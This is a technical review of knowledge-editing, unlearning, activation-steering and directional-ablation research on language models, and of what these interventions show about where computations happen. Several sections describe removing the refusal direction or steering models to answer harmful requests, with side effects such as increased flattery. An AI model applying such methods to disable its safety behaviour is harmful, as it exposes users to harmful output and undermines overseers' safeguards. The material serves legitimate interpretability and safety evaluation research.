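In September 2026, a study found an effect of MEMIT that no single layer's update produces. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, used MEMIT to edit 1,000 facts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He then asked the model about facts he hadn't edited, while showing it passages that contradicted its memory. For each question he computed

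$$M = \log P(\text{passage's answer}) - \log P(\text{remembered answer})$$

A large positive $M$ means that the model strongly favours the passage's answer, and a large negative $M$ means that it strongly favours the answer from its memory. After orienting these margins towards the passage's answer, Anand calculated a *dispersion ratio* by dividing their standard deviation after editing by their standard deviation before. A low ratio means that the model treats different cases more alike after editing. For example, if margins of −10, 0 and 10 became −5, 0 and 5, the ratio would be 0.5.

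MEMIT lowered the ratio to 0.62, while random changes of the same size left it at 0.98. A smaller spread isn't harmful in itself, but the edited model's accuracy also fell from 59.2% to 45.4% in a test with documents from a search system. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell much less, from 62.75% to 60.5%.

Anand saved the update for each of the five edited layers, so he could add any combination of them to the original model. Adding one layer's update alone gave a ratio between 0.97 and 1.03, which is almost no effect. Adding any four gave a ratio between 0.79 and 0.85, about half the effect of adding all five. He concludes that the updates have to be interpreted together.

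The updates to the five layers may act jointly simply because the effect rises steeply with their total size. If the effect grew with the cube of the number of layers updated, one layer would produce $(1/5)^3$, or less than 1%, of the full effect, and four would produce $(4/5)^3$, or about 51%. The ratios would then be 1.00 and 0.81, both within the ranges Anand measured. Applying one layer's update at five times its strength would help test this. MEMIT also fits each update to activations that already include the effects of earlier updates, so the updates may depend on one another, as the erasers in concept scrubbing do.

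Either way, a single-layer sweep would have found nothing here. The study also shows that edits can appear to succeed even when they badly damage the model. All 1,000 MEMIT edits made to Mistral-7B with the published settings appeared to succeed, but the model's MMLU score fell to 24.25%, about what guessing would give.

### What remains after an edit

Even a successful edit may leave the old fact in place. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (May 2026) trained a filter that switches off a small share of an edited layer's weights, and tested it on edits it had not been trained on. The table shows how often the model then preferred its original answer again.

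| Model | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 82 | 74 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 79 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68 | 70 |

MEMIT's edits, which were spread over several layers, were about as easy to reverse as ROME's edits to one layer, even though the filter acted on only one of the layers MEMIT had changed. In GPT-2 XL, the filter switched off only 0.9% of the edited weights. The comparison isn't exact, because each ROME model contained one edit and each MEMIT model contained 1,000.

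Holmov and colleagues conclude that both methods suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. The edited layers write an unusually strong signal, and later attention layers weight it so heavily that it overpowers the original answer. Later feed-forward layers continue much as before. The test facts covered the same ten kinds of relation as the training facts, so the filter may partly have learned to favour common answers. But it wasn't trained on these particular facts, so most of the right answers probably came from the model.

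The result makes sense because MEMIT divides one change among the layers instead of giving each layer a full copy. Full copies could protect an edit against the loss of a layer, but if the shares are only just enough together, the edit may depend on all of them.

### When the edit misses an entrance

Removing knowledge permanently is harder than changing an answer, because the knowledge must not come back when someone trains the model further. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that existing methods fail partly because they edit only the feed-forward parts of the model. Some of a model's knowledge of a concept is already in its token embeddings, the vectors at the start of the residual stream.

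Their method, EMBER, splits the embeddings into features that several tokens share, and subtracts the features specific to the concept being removed. For each of 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, this changed the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. They tested EMBER alone and together with a method that removes directions from feed-forward weights across layers. The table gives accuracy on four-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. The aim is low accuracy on the concept and high accuracy on similar topics.

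| What they edited | Gemma-2-2B: concept | Similar topics | Llama-3.1-8B: concept | Similar topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 49.4 | 86.4 | 45.8 | 85.4 |
| Feed-forward weights across layers | 43.7 | 69.9 | 43.8 | 75.1 |
| Both | 37.7 | 77.8 | 29.1 | 76.4 |

On Llama, editing a few embeddings removed almost as much knowledge of the concept as editing feed-forward weights across layers, and did less harm to related knowledge. After further training on a small amount of text about the concept, Llama's accuracy recovered to only 35% with both edits, compared with 70–76% with earlier methods. The feed-forward edit also differs in that comparison, so the embedding edit, EMBER, may not explain the whole gap. But adding EMBER to two of the earlier methods lowered the recovered accuracy by 31–33% on Llama and 16–24% on Gemma.

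The gains weren't uniform. When Gemma had to write its own answers, adding EMBER to one method raised its accuracy on the concept from 2.1% to 10.1%, though its accuracy on similar topics also rose, from 41.9% to 69.1%. The researchers had tuned the settings for multiple-choice questions.

Editing the feed-forward part of every layer helps when it is unclear which of those parts holds a concept, but it doesn't remove what other components contribute. For example, if the embeddings supply 3 units of a signal and the feed-forward parts supply 7, a perfect edit to every feed-forward part still leaves 3 units in the residual stream, where every layer can read them.

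Weight orthogonalization and directional ablation leave no such gap for the direction they target, because both also remove it from what the embeddings supply.

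## What side effects do interventions at many layers have?

Removing a direction everywhere in the residual stream also removes it from any other computation that used it. Suppose another feature has a unit direction $f$ whose cosine similarity to the removed unit direction $r$ is 0.3. Ablation turns $f$ into $f - 0.3r$, whose squared length is $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$, so the feature loses about 5% of its length.

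Removing the same $r$ at more layers takes nothing more from $f$, but removing a different direction at each layer can remove more of it. For example, if $f$ has a cosine of 0.3 with each of eight perpendicular directions, and the stream carries $f$ through all eight edits, $f$ loses 72% of its squared length.

Comparing a steering direction with the directions of other behaviours gives only a limited prediction of its side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours in three models. They steered one behaviour at a time, at a single middle layer, and had another model score the answers for all 67 on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation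 in side effects.

Similarity between steering directions is a limited predictor of side effects, partly because it is symmetric and can't capture effects that depend on which direction is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by using unsteered text to estimate how a direction changes through the next few layers. Their method gave the right sign for 68–78% of the side effects they flagged as large.

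Studies disagree on whether a steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicts its effect on refusal. In Ong and colleagues' data, vectors more similar to the refusal direction didn't have a larger effect. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites an earlier study in which similarity did predict how much a vector reduced safety, though removing the refusal direction from the vector didn't fully restore safety. A low cosine similarity to the refusal direction is therefore weak evidence that a vector will leave refusal intact.

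Steering a single layer caused all the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured, so these effects don't require interventions at many layers. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, which suggests that the choice of direction is the main cause.

### The same direction at another depth

Using one layer's direction at every layer assumes that it means the same thing in all of them. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked difference-of-means directions through the layers where a concept takes shape. The directions at the start and end of this stretch had an average cosine similarity of 0.285, corresponding to an angle of about 73 degrees.

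With a cosine that low, removing the exit direction at the entry layer leaves 92% of the squared length of the concept's own direction there. It also deletes whatever else lies along the exit direction at that layer. Steering has a similar problem, because adding 10 units along the exit direction moves the entry layer's stream only 2.85 units along the concept's direction and 9.6 units at right angles to it.

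Directions don't always differ this much between layers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that three vectors for Gemma-3 12B, taken from layers between 12 and 41, had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, although they also came from different kinds of prompt. A fourth vector didn't align with them. For comparison, cosines between random directions in the models tested typically differ from zero by about 0.02.

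Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can still have similar effects, because later layers transform what they receive. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for reasoning at different layers and found that they performed about equally well. The changes that the earlier vectors caused didn't simply match the vectors trained for later layers. Yet by the final layer, the changes from all but the last vector had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. The right vector for an early layer can therefore be quite different from the right vector for a late one, which is a reason not to copy a vector from layer to layer. In such cases the harm comes from using the wrong direction, which can happen at each added layer.

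### Too far from normal activations

Suppose a model's activations have an average component of 2 along some direction on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding 2 units at one layer raises the average to 4, which is unusual but probably does occur on ordinary text. Adding 2 units at each of eight layers raises it to 18, or 16 standard deviations above normal, unless the layers in between counteract the additions. The later layers were not trained on such values, so their output may be meaningless.

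In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) looked for this kind of damage in summaries. They steered 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters while the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. Their difference-of-means vectors changed the topic, sentiment or reading difficulty of the summaries as intended. Toxicity was harder to induce and usually appeared only at steering strengths above 2.

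As the strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the steering. For example, a small Llama model's normal summary of one article had an airline backtracking after public criticism. With steering towards positive sentiment, the summary had the airline receiving praise for reassuring its passengers. At still higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the vector. To check their automatic measures, the researchers had another language model rate 250 summaries from 0 to 1. These ratings appear to come from steering for simpler language:

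| Steering strength | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the source | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Fluent | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Fluency fell faster than faithfulness here, so invented facts are not always the first side effect to appear. Braun and colleagues note that steering for sentiment led to far more invented facts than steering for reading difficulty.

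Only the steering strength changed along each row, so it is the clearest cause of the decline. The direction may matter too, because steering for toxicity damaged the text at lower strengths than steering for sentiment did. But the researchers didn't scale their vectors to a common length, so a strength of 1 can mean a larger change to the activations for one property than for another. They describe the steered layers only as middle to late and didn't vary how many they steered, so their results can't show whether spreading the same total change over more layers helps or hurts.

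Braun and colleagues attribute the decline to activations outside the normal range, but they didn't measure how far the activations had moved. One of their experiments supports this explanation. When they skipped tokens whose activations were already further along the direction than the average positive example, steering damaged the text less but also gave weaker control.

### Zero is not the same as normal

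Directional ablation never adds anything to an activation, but it can still produce an unusual one, because a component of zero may be far from the normal value when the behaviour is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, proposed a correction called affine concept editing. An affine function is a linear one plus a constant, and here the constant is the normal value. Let $\mu_{-}$ be the average activation without the behaviour, $\mu_{+}$ the average with it, and $r$ the unit vector from $\mu_{-}$ to $\mu_{+}$. The edit is

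$$x' = x - r(r\cdot x) + r(r\cdot \mu_{-}) + \alpha(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})$$

The first two terms are ordinary ablation. The third restores the baseline, and the last sets how much of the behaviour to put back, from none at $\alpha = 0$ to the average amount at $\alpha = 1$.

Suppose again that $r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and that the average component along $r$ is 5 without the behaviour and 8 with it. The activation $x = (5, 5, 3)$ has a component of 7. Ablation turns it into $(0.8, -0.6, 3)$, whose component is zero. This is 5 units below the average without the behaviour, although the two averages are only 3 units apart. Restoring the baseline adds $5r = (3, 4, 0)$ and gives $(3.8, 3.4, 3)$, whose component is 5.

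Marshall and colleagues tested this on refusal in ten models. In one of them, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer, plain ablation produced strings of numbers and word fragments, while the affine edit with $\alpha = 0$ produced coherent text. They inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

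The two edits may differ in the number of layers as well as the baseline. The affine edit acted at a single layer near the middle of the network, while the failed ablation replicated Arditi and colleagues' method, which acts at every layer, so the number of layers changed too if the replication did the same. The transformers in the original refusal study tolerated plain ablation at every layer quite well, so zero was probably close enough to a normal value in those models.

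Applying the affine edit at many layers would require a separate baseline for each layer. If the component is normally 5 at layer 10 and 9 at layer 20, setting it to 5 at both layers leaves it 4 units too low at layer 20. Activation capping has less of this problem because its minimum comes from recorded activations.

### SteeringSafety

The broadest of these tests of unintended changes to safety is by Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*. They compared five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 17 datasets that cover seven areas:

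- harmfulness, meaning whether the model answers harmful requests
- bias, both explicit and implicit
- hallucination, both against a supplied document and without one
- social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, such as avoiding common misconceptions
- normative judgment, covering moral dilemmas and political views

They steered the models to answer more harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured how scores changed on all the datasets outside the steered area. *Entanglement*, their measure of side effects, is the root mean square of these changes, so improvements count as much as losses. For example, changes of −20, 10 and 0 points give an entanglement of about 13.

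The five methods differ in what they do to the activations and at how many layers:

| Method | Edit | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | removes the difference of means | all |
| ACE | removes it and restores the baseline | one |
| CAA | adds the difference of means | one |
| PCA | adds the main axis of variation | one |
| LAT | adds the main axis of variation between random pairs | several |

LAT starts a quarter of the way through the model and adds a separate vector at every second layer up to the selected one. If the starting layer is 6 and the selected layer is 10, it steers layers 6, 8 and 10.

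The next table gives the gain in the steered area divided by the entanglement, so higher is better.

| Steered area and model | DIM | ACE | CAA | PCA | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, Gemma | none | 5.96 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Harmfulness, Llama | 6.50 | 7.72 | 0.87 | 0.53 | −0.28 |
| Harmfulness, Qwen | 4.48 | 9.40 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Hallucination, Gemma | −0.66 | −0.96 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
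| Hallucination, Llama | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 1.71 | 0.19 |
| Hallucination, Qwen | 0.49 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Bias, Gemma | 5.22 | 2.00 | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
| Bias, Llama | 5.46 | 4.08 | 4.14 | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Bias, Qwen | 6.76 | 2.09 | −0.05 | 5.18 | 8.70 |

Scores for social behaviours fell most, by as much as 76%. Making models answer harmful requests also made them flatter users more and try harder to keep the conversation going. Steering against hallucination moved political views to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama.

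The two methods that act at several layers don't have consistently worse ratios. DIM, which acts at every layer, beats ACE on bias in all three models but loses to it on harmfulness in both models where a comparison is possible. LAT beats PCA in five of nine cases. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of layers, because DIM and ACE also differ in whether they restore the baseline, and LAT and PCA also differ in how they find their directions.

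The gap in the table for DIM may be the best hint that editing every layer does harm. Siu and colleagues rejected any direction that changed the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. On Gemma, every DIM direction for harmfulness failed this check, while ACE had one that passed. The cause could be the number of layers DIM edits or its lack of a baseline. Running plain ablation at one layer, or the affine edit at every layer, would help tell which.

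Some of the side effects came from steering inputs that didn't need it. Without the check on ordinary instructions, entanglement often more than doubled. When the researchers dropped the check but steered only prompts that resembled the target, harmfulness steering worked just as well, and entanglement fell nearly to its level with the check. The same approach worked badly for bias, probably because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary ones.

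### Controls that would separate the causes

Researchers can test whether harm comes from the direction itself by replacing that direction with random ones of the same size at the same layers. If the harm persists, the size or placement of the edit is enough to cause it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* did this in a band of middle layers, using eight random directions per model at each dose, and counted an effect as real only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions. Siu and colleagues compared steered models with unsteered ones, and Braun and colleagues compared steering with prompting. Neither comparison can rule out that any vector of the same length would have done similar harm.

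For ablation, a random direction of length one is too weak a control, as it was in Jalal-Kamali's study of clarifying questions. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a better control by splitting the training examples at random and taking the difference between the two groups' mean activations. This direction tends to lie where activations vary a lot, so removing it would be a larger edit than removing a direction chosen purely at random, though the size of the edit would still need checking.

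Another control is to compare methods' side effects at an equal effect on the target. A ratio like the one in SteeringSafety can't replace this comparison. Suppose method A improves the target score by 10 points and lowers other scores by 2, while method B improves it by 30 and lowers the others by 9. A has the better ratio, 5 against 3.3. But if A's side effects grow with the square of its effect, a 30-point improvement with A would lower other scores by 18 points, twice as much as with B.

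Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by varying each method's strength and plotting side effects against the effect on the target. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, including single-layer and all-layer versions of one method. Side effects generally grew with the effect on the target, and no steering method beat a well-written prompt on the target without causing more side effects. On the 9B model, the all-layer version raised the target score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2 and caused average damage of 0.12 on their normalized measure. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the damage came from using every layer.

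The third control is to vary the number of layers while keeping the direction and the total dose fixed. None of the studies in this section did this. For ablation, researchers can't choose the dose, because it depends on what each activation contains, but they could record it by adding up the lengths of the components removed at each layer. Later edits remove only what the model has written back, so ablation at 80 layers may have a much smaller total dose than one would expect from the number of layers.

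### Narrow harms and broad tests

The small losses on MMLU after refusal ablation and CircuitSteer suggest that general knowledge is mostly preserved, but they are little evidence about other side effects. MMLU also averages over many subjects, so a large loss in a narrow area can barely change the score. If an intervention left a model guessing on 1% of the questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 80% to 25%, the overall score would drop by only 0.55 points. In SteeringSafety, entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% even though social behaviours changed drastically.

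Testing with short answers also hides damage. Siu and colleagues limited models to one token on multiple-choice questions and 64 tokens on other tasks. A one-token answer can't show the repetition that Braun and colleagues found in summaries.

Tests can also miss a harm because their prompts don't trigger it. For this reason, Ong and colleagues used six kinds of prompt, including coding tasks, messages from angry customers and requests that only sound harmful. Yang and colleagues found that on prompts in languages other than English, steering often kept its effect on the target but the answers became less relevant and less fluent, so tests in English alone would have underestimated the harm.

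A model's answers about itself can fail to show how an intervention changed its behavior, so the behavior has to be tested directly. In the risk-taking study, directions built from a model's own choices in gambling-like games changed its play by a median of 42 standard deviations of the random control. Its answers to questionnaires about risk moved by 1.8, which is within the range that random directions produced.

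## What does success at every layer show about where the computation happens?

If removing a direction at every layer stops a behaviour, and controls rule out general damage, the behaviour depends on that direction somewhere in the model. This result doesn't show which layer writes the signal, which layer uses it, or how many layers take part. Small made-up networks illustrate this well because we know exactly how they work.

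### Three networks that look the same

Three hypothetical networks have four layers each. In each network, the residual stream starts with no component along a direction $r$, and some of the layers add to that component. Its total after layer 4, $s$, determines the strength of a behaviour, which is $\min(s, 1)$.

- In the single-writer network, only layer 2 writes along $r$, and it writes 1.
- In the redundant network, layers 2 and 3 each write 1, and either is enough.
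- In the shared network, all four layers write 0.25.

Silencing a layer means stopping it from writing along $r$, as weight orthogonalization of that layer alone would do. The table gives the strength of the behaviour.

| Intervention | Single writer | Redundant | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove $r$ after every layer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove $r$ after layer 4 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
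| Silence layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Silence layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Silence layer 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Silence layer 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Removing $r$ at every layer stops the behaviour in all three networks. Silencing one layer at a time gives a different pattern in each, and in the redundant network no single layer seems to matter.

Removing $r$ after layer 4 alone works as well as removing it everywhere, even though layer 4 writes nothing in two of the networks. This is because removal from the stream blocks the signal even at layers that only pass it along. In the single-writer network, one removal after layer 2, 3 or 4 is enough, since layer 2's signal passes through all three points. A researcher who edits every layer and succeeds can't tell which edits caused the success.

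Silencing every layer would stop the behaviour in many differently organised networks. Suppose that a behaviour is either on or off, and that silencing more layers never brings it back. With four layers, there are 166 ways in which the behaviour could depend on them and still stop when all four are silent. In 113 of these, silencing any one layer on its own has no effect, and in 16 of those, silencing any two together has no effect either. These numbers count logical possibilities and don't estimate how often real models work in each way.

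### Tests that separate the cases

A single-layer sweep identifies layer 2 in the single-writer network and shows four equal drops in the shared one, but it misses redundancy. Later layers may also make up for the silenced one or, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, stop counteracting it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) suggest treating backup attention heads as redundant parts, either of which is enough, but add that backups usually replace only part of what is lost. If a backup restores 70% of an effect, a sweep still shows the other 30%, so redundancy in real models may shrink the measured effect more often than it hides it.

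The sweep also needs a graded measure. If we counted the behaviour in the shared network as present whenever $s$ is at least 0.5, silencing any one layer would leave $s$ at 0.75 and appear to change nothing, so the network would look redundant. Counting refusals can hide small contributions in the same way, but measuring the probability of a refusal might reveal them.

Other tests silence several layers at once:

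| Layers silenced | Single writer | Redundant | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except 1; 2; 3; 4 | 0; 1; 0; 0 | 0; 1; 1; 0 | 0.25 each time |
| 1; 1–2; 1–3; 1–4 | 1; 0; 0; 0 | 1; 1; 0; 0 | 0.75; 0.5; 0.25; 0 |
| 4; 3–4; 2–4; 1–4 | 1; 1; 0; 0 | 1; 1; 0; 0 | 0.75; 0.5; 0.25; 0 |
| Any pair | 0 if it includes layer 2 | 0 only for layers 2 and 3 | 0.5 |

The test in the first row leaves one layer out of the full intervention. This shows whether that layer can produce the behaviour by itself, and it identifies both layers that write the signal in the redundant network. It misses layers that work only together. If the behaviour needed one signal from layer 2 and another from layer 3, leaving out just one of those layers would not restore it. The five MEMIT updates that Anand tested behaved somewhat like this, since each had almost no effect alone.

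Leaving a layer out is informative in this way only if the intervention acts on what each layer writes to the stream. If we instead remove $r$ from the stream after every layer except layer 2, layer 2's signal lasts only until the removal after layer 3 and never reaches the output. Ablating the stream and orthogonalizing the weights are equivalent when they cover the whole model, but not when they skip a layer.

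The second and third rows add layers cumulatively, one from the front and the other from the back. In the redundant network, the behaviour stops when we reach layer 3 from the front but layer 2 from the back. Either series alone would suggest a single layer, and we can tell that at least two are involved only because the series disagree. If the behaviour needed both layers, it would stop at layer 2 from the front and at layer 3 from the back. The test can't show whether any layers between the two stopping points are also involved. For example, a network where layers 1 and 3 are redundant gives the same results in both series as one where layers 1, 2 and 3 are redundant.

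Silencing pairs of layers would tell those two networks apart, because silencing layers 1 and 3 together stops the behaviour only in the first. But testing pairs misses redundancy among three or more layers, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. An 80-layer model has 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that trying every combination of components isn't feasible as a general method.

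### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

Another approach, which takes less compute, is activation patching in both directions. *Noising* copies activations from an altered prompt into a run on the normal prompt. If this breaks the behaviour, the patched part is necessary for it. *Denoising* copies activations from the normal prompt into a run on the altered one, and a part is sufficient if patching it restores the behaviour.

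Noising and denoising can give opposite results. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) explains that every input to a component is on in an intact run. Noising switches one off, which affects a component that needs all its inputs but not one that needs only one of them. Denoising starts with every input off and switches one on, so it finds redundant inputs but misses those that are only useful together.

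Chen and colleagues used this difference to sort the connections in GPT-2 small, on the task where the model has to identify Mary as the person John gives the drink to. They classed a connection as part of an AND gate if they found it only by noising, an OR gate if they found it only by denoising, and an "adder" if they found it by both. By this classification, the redundant network is an OR gate and the shared network is an adder.

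They then removed one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component. Removing one connection had little effect with OR gates. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one with AND gates, and much more with adders. These results are partly built into the method, because a connection only counts as part of an OR gate if noising fails to find it. It is more informative that redundant connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, while the inputs to AND gates typically came from components with different functions.

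It is unclear how common redundancy is. A greedy search that tested connections one by one found nearly equal numbers of all three kinds, while a method that trains a mask over all the connections found mostly adders. Methods that use only noising also found different connections depending on the search order or the random starting values.

None of these tests alone shows what a layer does with a signal. Suppose silencing component A weakens the output and changes what a later component B writes. A may act through B, or it may act directly while B only boosts or dampens the signal. To tell these apart, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves A's other connections unchanged. If changing only what B receives from A weakens the output as much as silencing A did, A acts through B.

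### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to choose the layer that ROME edits. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, first reported that the layer causal tracing singles out need not be the best one to edit. It compared the two layers fact by fact, whereas earlier work had compared them on average over many facts.

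The researchers used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject to make the model less likely to give the correct answer. They then restored the original feed-forward outputs in five adjacent layers at a time. The tracing effect at a layer is the share of the lost probability that this restores. Next, they used ROME to write a false answer at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

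If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

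Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation is probably between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Editing five layers, to match the five restored in tracing, didn't improve the agreement between tracing and editing success either.

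Tracing was most useful when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which is almost the same problem that tracing poses. Even then it added only about 3 points.

The researchers suggest that many layers *could* store a fact and only some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what another has stored. The single-writer network shows how this might work. Adding −1 along $r$ at any of the four layers cancels the signal from layer 2, so the edit succeeds everywhere although only layer 2 writes the signal. Real layers transform what they receive, so where an edit enters the stream should matter more. They acknowledge this difficulty and leave testing the hypothesis to later work.

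### Later tests

Wang and Veitch (2025) made a similar argument about steering in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They started from an earlier method that makes Alpaca-7B more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method picks the heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones. With ordinary difference-of-means vectors, steering these heads clearly worked better than steering 16 random ones, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

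The advantage might instead come from the vectors, since a head that separates the answers badly also gives a noisy vector. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of truthful and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, changing the chosen heads worked about as well as applying the same training to the whole model, but changing random heads often worked equally well. They also trained edits at 24 single heads picked at random. Five of these edits worked as well as training the whole model, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

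They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour. This seems right for edits that impose a behaviour, at least when nobody has tried other locations. They offer as one reading of their results that truthfulness has no location, but this doesn't follow, because training may build a new route through a head that the original model never used for this purpose. The result also comes from one model and one behaviour, and the chosen heads still did slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

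Removing a direction differs from training an edit because it adds nothing for later layers to use. If removing the direction stops a behaviour, that is still evidence that the original model depended on the direction, but not evidence of where the model used it.

The layer that causal tracing identifies for a fact can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it was layer 16, 12 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, and layer 18 or 14 for the Space Needle being in Seattle. These are only a few examples, but shifts of this size matter for a method that edits one layer.

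*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) gives more support to tracing as a guide to where to edit. It compared models that fill in masked words over several steps with ordinary language models of the same size, which write from left to right. In both kinds, tracing pointed to the feed-forward parts of the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Editing 500 facts at once with MEMIT also worked best at that token, in a similar, overlapping range of layers. Because the two ranges didn't match exactly, the researchers chose the layers to edit by measuring the results directly.

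This is consistent with the earlier study, because tracing can find a good region for facts on average and still miss the best layer for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject is important. Tracing also has limited resolution by design. Park and Jo restore several adjacent layers together when tracing attention and feed-forward parts, because restoring a single layer has little effect. This would happen if many layers each contributed a little, as in the shared network, or if the layers were redundant but restoring the missing information took more than one of them.

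### Does an intervention need a location?

One position is that an intervention is a tool, so it needs to work but doesn't need to explain the computation. Researchers can measure whether removing a direction stops a behaviour, how often it fails and what else it changes without knowing which layer matters. The editing results support this view, because trying layers and measuring the results was a better guide to editing than tracing was, and a theory of where the model stores a fact added almost nothing.

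The opposing position is that without knowing where the computation happens, nobody can predict when the tool will fail. Suppose that removing $r$ stops a behaviour on every test prompt, but on prompts in another language, layer 3 writes the same signal along a different direction. Someone who knows that layers 2 and 3 write the signal can check what those layers do on the new prompts, but someone who knows only that removing $r$ everywhere worked has to test the behaviour again on every new kind of prompt, and may not think of the kind that fails. Wang and Veitch note a similar problem with monitoring, where watching a few heads for signs of untruthfulness is only safe if the model can't produce the behaviour without those heads.

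The tool position seems right about cases like those already tested, and its critics seem right about new ones. But knowing the location may not be enough to predict failures. Park and Jo found the same location in both kinds of model, and edits with one-token answers worked in both. With longer answers, the edits failed much more often in the models that fill in masked words, because these models pass through half-finished answers that the edit had never been fitted to. Predicting failures therefore requires knowing how the rest of the model uses a signal, as well as which layer writes it.

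### What to report

A paper that only claims that its intervention works needs good tests of the behaviour and of side effects. If it also offers the success as evidence about mechanism, it should report several other things:

- **The claim itself.** It should state whether the layers in question write the signal, carry it or use it, and on which prompts.
- **Smaller versions of the same intervention.** The effect of removal everywhere means more next to the effect of removal after the last layer only and at each layer alone. All of these should use the same model and a graded measure. The single-layer and all-layer tests in *LEACE*, for example, used different models.
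- **Combinations of layers.** Leaving out one layer at a time and adding layers from both ends takes about three runs per layer, far fewer than testing all pairs. The paper should also list the combinations it didn't test, since redundancy among those layers remains possible.
- **Equally good edits elsewhere.** Random layers or heads should get the same training and tuning as the chosen ones. Otherwise a better result may only reflect a better edit.
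- **Results for individual prompts and rephrasings.** An average can point to one region even if the important layer differs from prompt to prompt.
- **A prediction for new cases.** If the researchers believe that layer 2 writes the signal and layer 3 can replace it, they should predict the effect of silencing each layer, and both together, on prompts they haven't yet used. Removal everywhere can't test this prediction, because it would stop the behaviour whether or not they were right about the layers.
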